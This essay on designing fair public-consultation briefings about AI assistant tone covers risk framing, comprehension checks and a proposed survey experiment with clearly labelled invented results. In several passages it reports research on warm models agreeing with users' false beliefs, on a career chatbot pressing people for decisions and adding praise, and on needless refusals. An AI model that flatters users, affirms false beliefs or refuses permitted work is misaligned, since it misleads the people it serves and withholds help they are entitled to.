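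An unsolved problem often affects every option. Both plain and warm assistants may agree with a false belief, so a briefing that mentions this only for the warm assistant makes a shared weakness look like a drawback of warmth. Respondents may also take "unsolved" to mean "hopeless". On one demanding test in autumn 2026, four leading models gave between 2 and 17 wrong answers per 100 questions. Nobody can promise zero, but respondents can see from these figures how close the best systems come. Given what van der Bles and colleagues found about unquantified statements, such figures should also help keep the briefing credible.

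### One question, rewritten

The left column below is an invented survey item that would mislead people without saying anything wildly false. The right column replaces it line by line, using measurements by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher.

| Misleading version | Fairer version |
|---|---|
| Research shows that friendly AI makes 60% more mistakes. | In a study published in 2026, Oxford researchers trained five AI models from 2024 to be warmer. On average, the warmer versions got about 7 more answers wrong in every 100. The original models got between 4 and 35 wrong, depending on the test. |
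| (Nothing on whether this could change) | Better training might reduce the difference. Nobody yet knows by how much. |
| (Nothing on what warmth offers) | Some people want an assistant to be kind and patient. Others dislike it when a machine sounds human. |
| Companies cannot stop friendly AI from misleading people. | No company can yet guarantee that an assistant, warm or plain, will never agree with a false belief. |
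| Would you still want a friendly AI? | If the difference stays at about 7 answers in 100, which tone should a company's assistant have by default? |
| (No second question) | If better training removed the difference, which tone should it have? |
| Yes / No | Warm / Plain / Wait for better training, and keep the present tone until then / I reject this choice / I don't know |

The new version is more than five times as long, which is a drawback, but it also removes the less obvious faults in "Would you still want." That wording implies that a sensible person would now change their mind, and it asks about the respondent's own assistant when the company is choosing a default for everyone.

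### The reasons behind the wording

The 60% in the first line is accurate, but it is a relative figure, so readers cannot tell from it how many mistakes to expect. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* gives the example of breast cancer screening, which some say "reduces the risk of dying from breast cancer by 25%" and others say saves one woman in a thousand. *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction* cites systematic reviews in which relative figures made treatments seem more effective and people more likely to choose them. A briefing should therefore give absolute numbers and the starting level.

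Replacing the number with a word such as "often" would be no safer. *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014), a review of ten trials, found that people overestimated the risk of side effects when it was described in words.

Giving a source for each claim in the briefing lets participants and critics check it, and giving a date lets them see that it may be out of date. Dates matter more for AI than for most subjects, because a figure from 2024 models may not describe the assistant that people will use in 2027. Dates also prepare participants for revisions. Gretton and Mastroianni describe an experiment in which changes in COVID-19 advice damaged experts' credibility less when people had read beforehand that such changes were a normal sign of progress.

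The briefing should also state whether the cost is unavoidable, results from current methods or is only the researcher's assumption. Participants may accept a loss that no system could avoid but want a company to work on one that better training could remove. If the figure is an assumption, the briefing should introduce it with "suppose" so that participants don't take it as fact.

The briefing should state that a plain tone loses the kindness some people asked for as clearly as it states that a warm tone brings extra errors. Because people mind losing what they have, half the participants could start from a warm assistant and consider making it plainer, while the other half start from a plain one and consider making it warmer.

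Experts with opposing views should review the text before respondents see it. For this item, a reviewer who distrusts warm assistants would probably point out that the accuracy gap rose to 11.9 points when users expressed sadness. A reviewer who favours them might reply that instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had a smaller effect. Both points are true and relevant, and a writer working alone could easily miss either.

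Printing the reviewers' quarrel could make participants trust scientists less. Gretton and Mastroianni report that this happened when people read conflicting findings on red meat and cancer. The reviewers could instead agree on one description of their disagreement, such as "Researchers dispute whether explanations reduce accuracy, and the answer seems to depend on the type of data." Participants would then learn about the dispute without having to judge which expert is lying. Naming the reviewers would also help, since people who distrust scientists can see agreement between them as collusion.

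### Checking what people understood

*The Transparency Trap* (2026) concludes that AI disclaimers are ineffective, but the study did not measure whether its 52 respondents had noticed or read them. Without a comprehension check, a researcher cannot tell whether people considered a cost and accepted it or skipped the paragraph that described it.

People can also read carefully and still come away with a false belief. After seeing an example about privacy, a participant in Zhou and colleagues' study thought that a chatbot had been "able to pull a real person's medical records". A good way to check that people understood the rewritten item would be to ask them how many more answers in 100 the warmer models got wrong, and whether a plain assistant can guarantee that it will never agree with a false belief.

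People who fail the comprehension check should be able to reread the text and try again, and the main analysis should include them even if they fail again. Dropping them may make the groups no longer comparable. A longer briefing will usually produce more failures, so the people left in that group would be more patient or better educated than those left in the control group. A difference in their answers might then have nothing to do with the disclosure.

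The order of the options, and of the arguments for each, should vary at random so that it does not favour the same option every time. Order can still influence each person's answer.

### Accepting a refusal

An "I reject this choice" option lets people object to the trade-off without being mistaken for people who don't care. It should be separate from "I don't know", because someone who refuses on principle may be certain. A survey can invite them to give a reason but should not ask them to choose again.

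The best evidence for this last rule comes from a chatbot that helped young adults reflect on their careers. In a randomised trial, people who talked to it ended up slightly more doubtful about their plans than people who answered almost the same questions on a form. To find out why, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027), in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, went through all 17,930 conversation turns. When the chatbot asked for a decision, people answered without making one about 15% of the time, for example by combining the options or saying they did not know. The chatbot nearly always asked again. Just over half of these exchanges then ended in a decision, but people worded those decisions less firmly than any others.

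In the larger of the trial's two samples, people who received more requests from the chatbot to decide reported more doubt afterwards, after allowing for how doubtful they had been at the start. Each additional standard deviation in requests went with about a quarter of a standard deviation more doubt. The requests may not have caused the doubt, because the chatbot asked people more often when they were undecided, and such people might have ended up doubtful anyway. Of the 32 links tested, this was the only one that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. It was not significant in the smaller sample, and it had disappeared a month later.

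For a consultation, the weak decisions matter more than the doubt. A chatbot that presses people until they pick "warm" or "plain" will collect more answers, but people will have given some of them just to end the conversation. The career chatbot also added praise or reassurance to nearly half of its requests, which can make one option sound approved.

### Objections to disclosing anything

A briefing steers people even if its wording is accurate, because somebody has to decide which costs to mention. A sponsor that wanted a warm assistant, for example, could fill the briefing with true statements about loneliness. Leaving the costs out is no more neutral, because people would then choose as if there were none. The organiser should let each opposing reviewer nominate a fact that must appear, and should give random groups equally accurate versions that lean in opposite directions. If the results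 depend on the version, the organiser should publish both and not claim to have found a settled public view.

A disclosure can also affect people's views of things it didn't cover. After reading the cards, one participant in Zhou and colleagues' study concluded that AI "can not be trusted" at all. Someone who reacts this way to a briefing on warmth may reject both the warm and the plain assistant, and an analyst could misread that as a view about tone. Asking how much people trust each assistant would reveal this broader distrust.

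Another objection is that the word "unsolved" gives developers an excuse. A company might describe needless refusals as an unsolved problem, then cite the public's acceptance of them as a reason to do nothing. Yet researchers have reduced such refusals without making models much more willing to help with malicious requests. The briefing should therefore distinguish problems that nobody can fix yet from those this company has not fixed, and the outside reviewers, not the company, should decide which are which. It should also state how well the best available system performs. If people accept a fault on the condition that it cannot be fixed, their acceptance lapses when somebody fixes it, and the company has to ask them again.

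Disclosure also tires some people more than others. After reading the risk cards, those of Zhou and colleagues' participants who least enjoy analytical thinking became less confident in deciding when to use a chatbot. If such people give up halfway, the consultation will over-represent those who like reading briefings. An organiser can reduce the burden by randomly assigning people to groups that each consider only one or two of the conflicts. Explanations of how the technology works could be cut, since they made no clear difference in that experiment. The starting level and the options for refusing should stay, because people can misunderstand the whole question without them.

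### A proposed experiment

Nobody has yet carried out the study proposed here. It would test whether disclosing a cost changes people's answers, whether disclosing an unsolved problem does, and whether one disclosure changes the effect of the other.

A researcher would randomly assign people to four groups. Everyone reads two short texts of equal length, so that no group spends more time thinking about AI than another. The neutral texts describe how companies train chatbots and mention no drawbacks. Everyone then answers the same question, "Which tone should a company's AI assistant have by default?", with the five options from the rewritten item. The last column gives invented results.

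| Group | Texts | Share choosing "warm" |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Two neutral texts | 50% |
| Cost only | The rise in wrong answers, and a neutral text | 40% |
| Unsolved problem only | The missing guarantee, and a neutral text | 45% |
| Both | The rise in wrong answers and the missing guarantee | 45% |

The share should be calculated out of everyone in the group, including those who wait or refuse. Otherwise, a disclosure that made many people refuse could seem to shift the balance between warm and plain when it had only changed who was left.

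To compare two groups, the researcher needs this many people in each:

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The 1.96 sets the risk of finding a difference when none exists at 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size. For a fall from 50% to 40%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01, or about 385 people per group.

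Finding out whether the two disclosures affect each other takes more people. In the invented results, disclosing the cost reduces support for warmth by 10 points when people hear nothing about the unsolved problem, but has no effect when they do. Perhaps 7 extra errors seem minor to someone who has just learned that no assistant is fully reliable. The difference between those two effects, called an interaction, is 10 points. Estimating it uses four uncertain shares, so the sum in the square brackets roughly doubles, from 0.49 to about 0.98. The study would therefore need about 770 people per group, or 3,080 in total. Detecting an interaction of 5 points would take four times as many.

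The larger sample could also detect smaller effects. The warning that a chatbot might flatter its users reduced their willingness to return by 0.15 standard deviations, equivalent to moving a 50% share by about 6 points. An experiment with 385 people per group would probably miss an effect that small. With 770 per group, the researcher could combine the two groups that saw the cost and compare them with the two that did not. Each side would then have 1,540 people, enough to detect a 5-point difference.

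To test whether the wording sways people, half of those shown the cost could see it described as "7 more wrong answers" and the other half as "7 fewer right answers".

Four weeks later, everyone would answer the same question again without rereading the texts. Many would change their answer for no particular reason. In two studies reported in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people in up to ten sessions over two weeks which of two patients should receive a kidney. In controversial cases, people departed from their usual choice about 10–18% of the time. In the larger study, this implies that any two answers from the same person would differ nearly a fifth of the time. The researcher should therefore check whether the gaps between the groups last, rather than count how many individuals switch. To allow for a fifth of the participants dropping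 out, the first session needs about 3,850 people.

The second session should also ask people how many extra errors the warmer models made. If a gap between the groups has closed, it may have closed because people forgot the figure. If they still remember the figure, the original effect probably came from the wording or from having just read about a drawback.

In the last question, everyone would choose between a warm assistant that gets 17 answers in 100 wrong and a plain one that gets 10 wrong, with both numbers labelled as an example. This question has to come last because it reveals the warm assistant's higher error rate to the people who had not heard about it. If they now choose as the others do, the disclosure probably changed the question people thought they were answering rather than their preferences.
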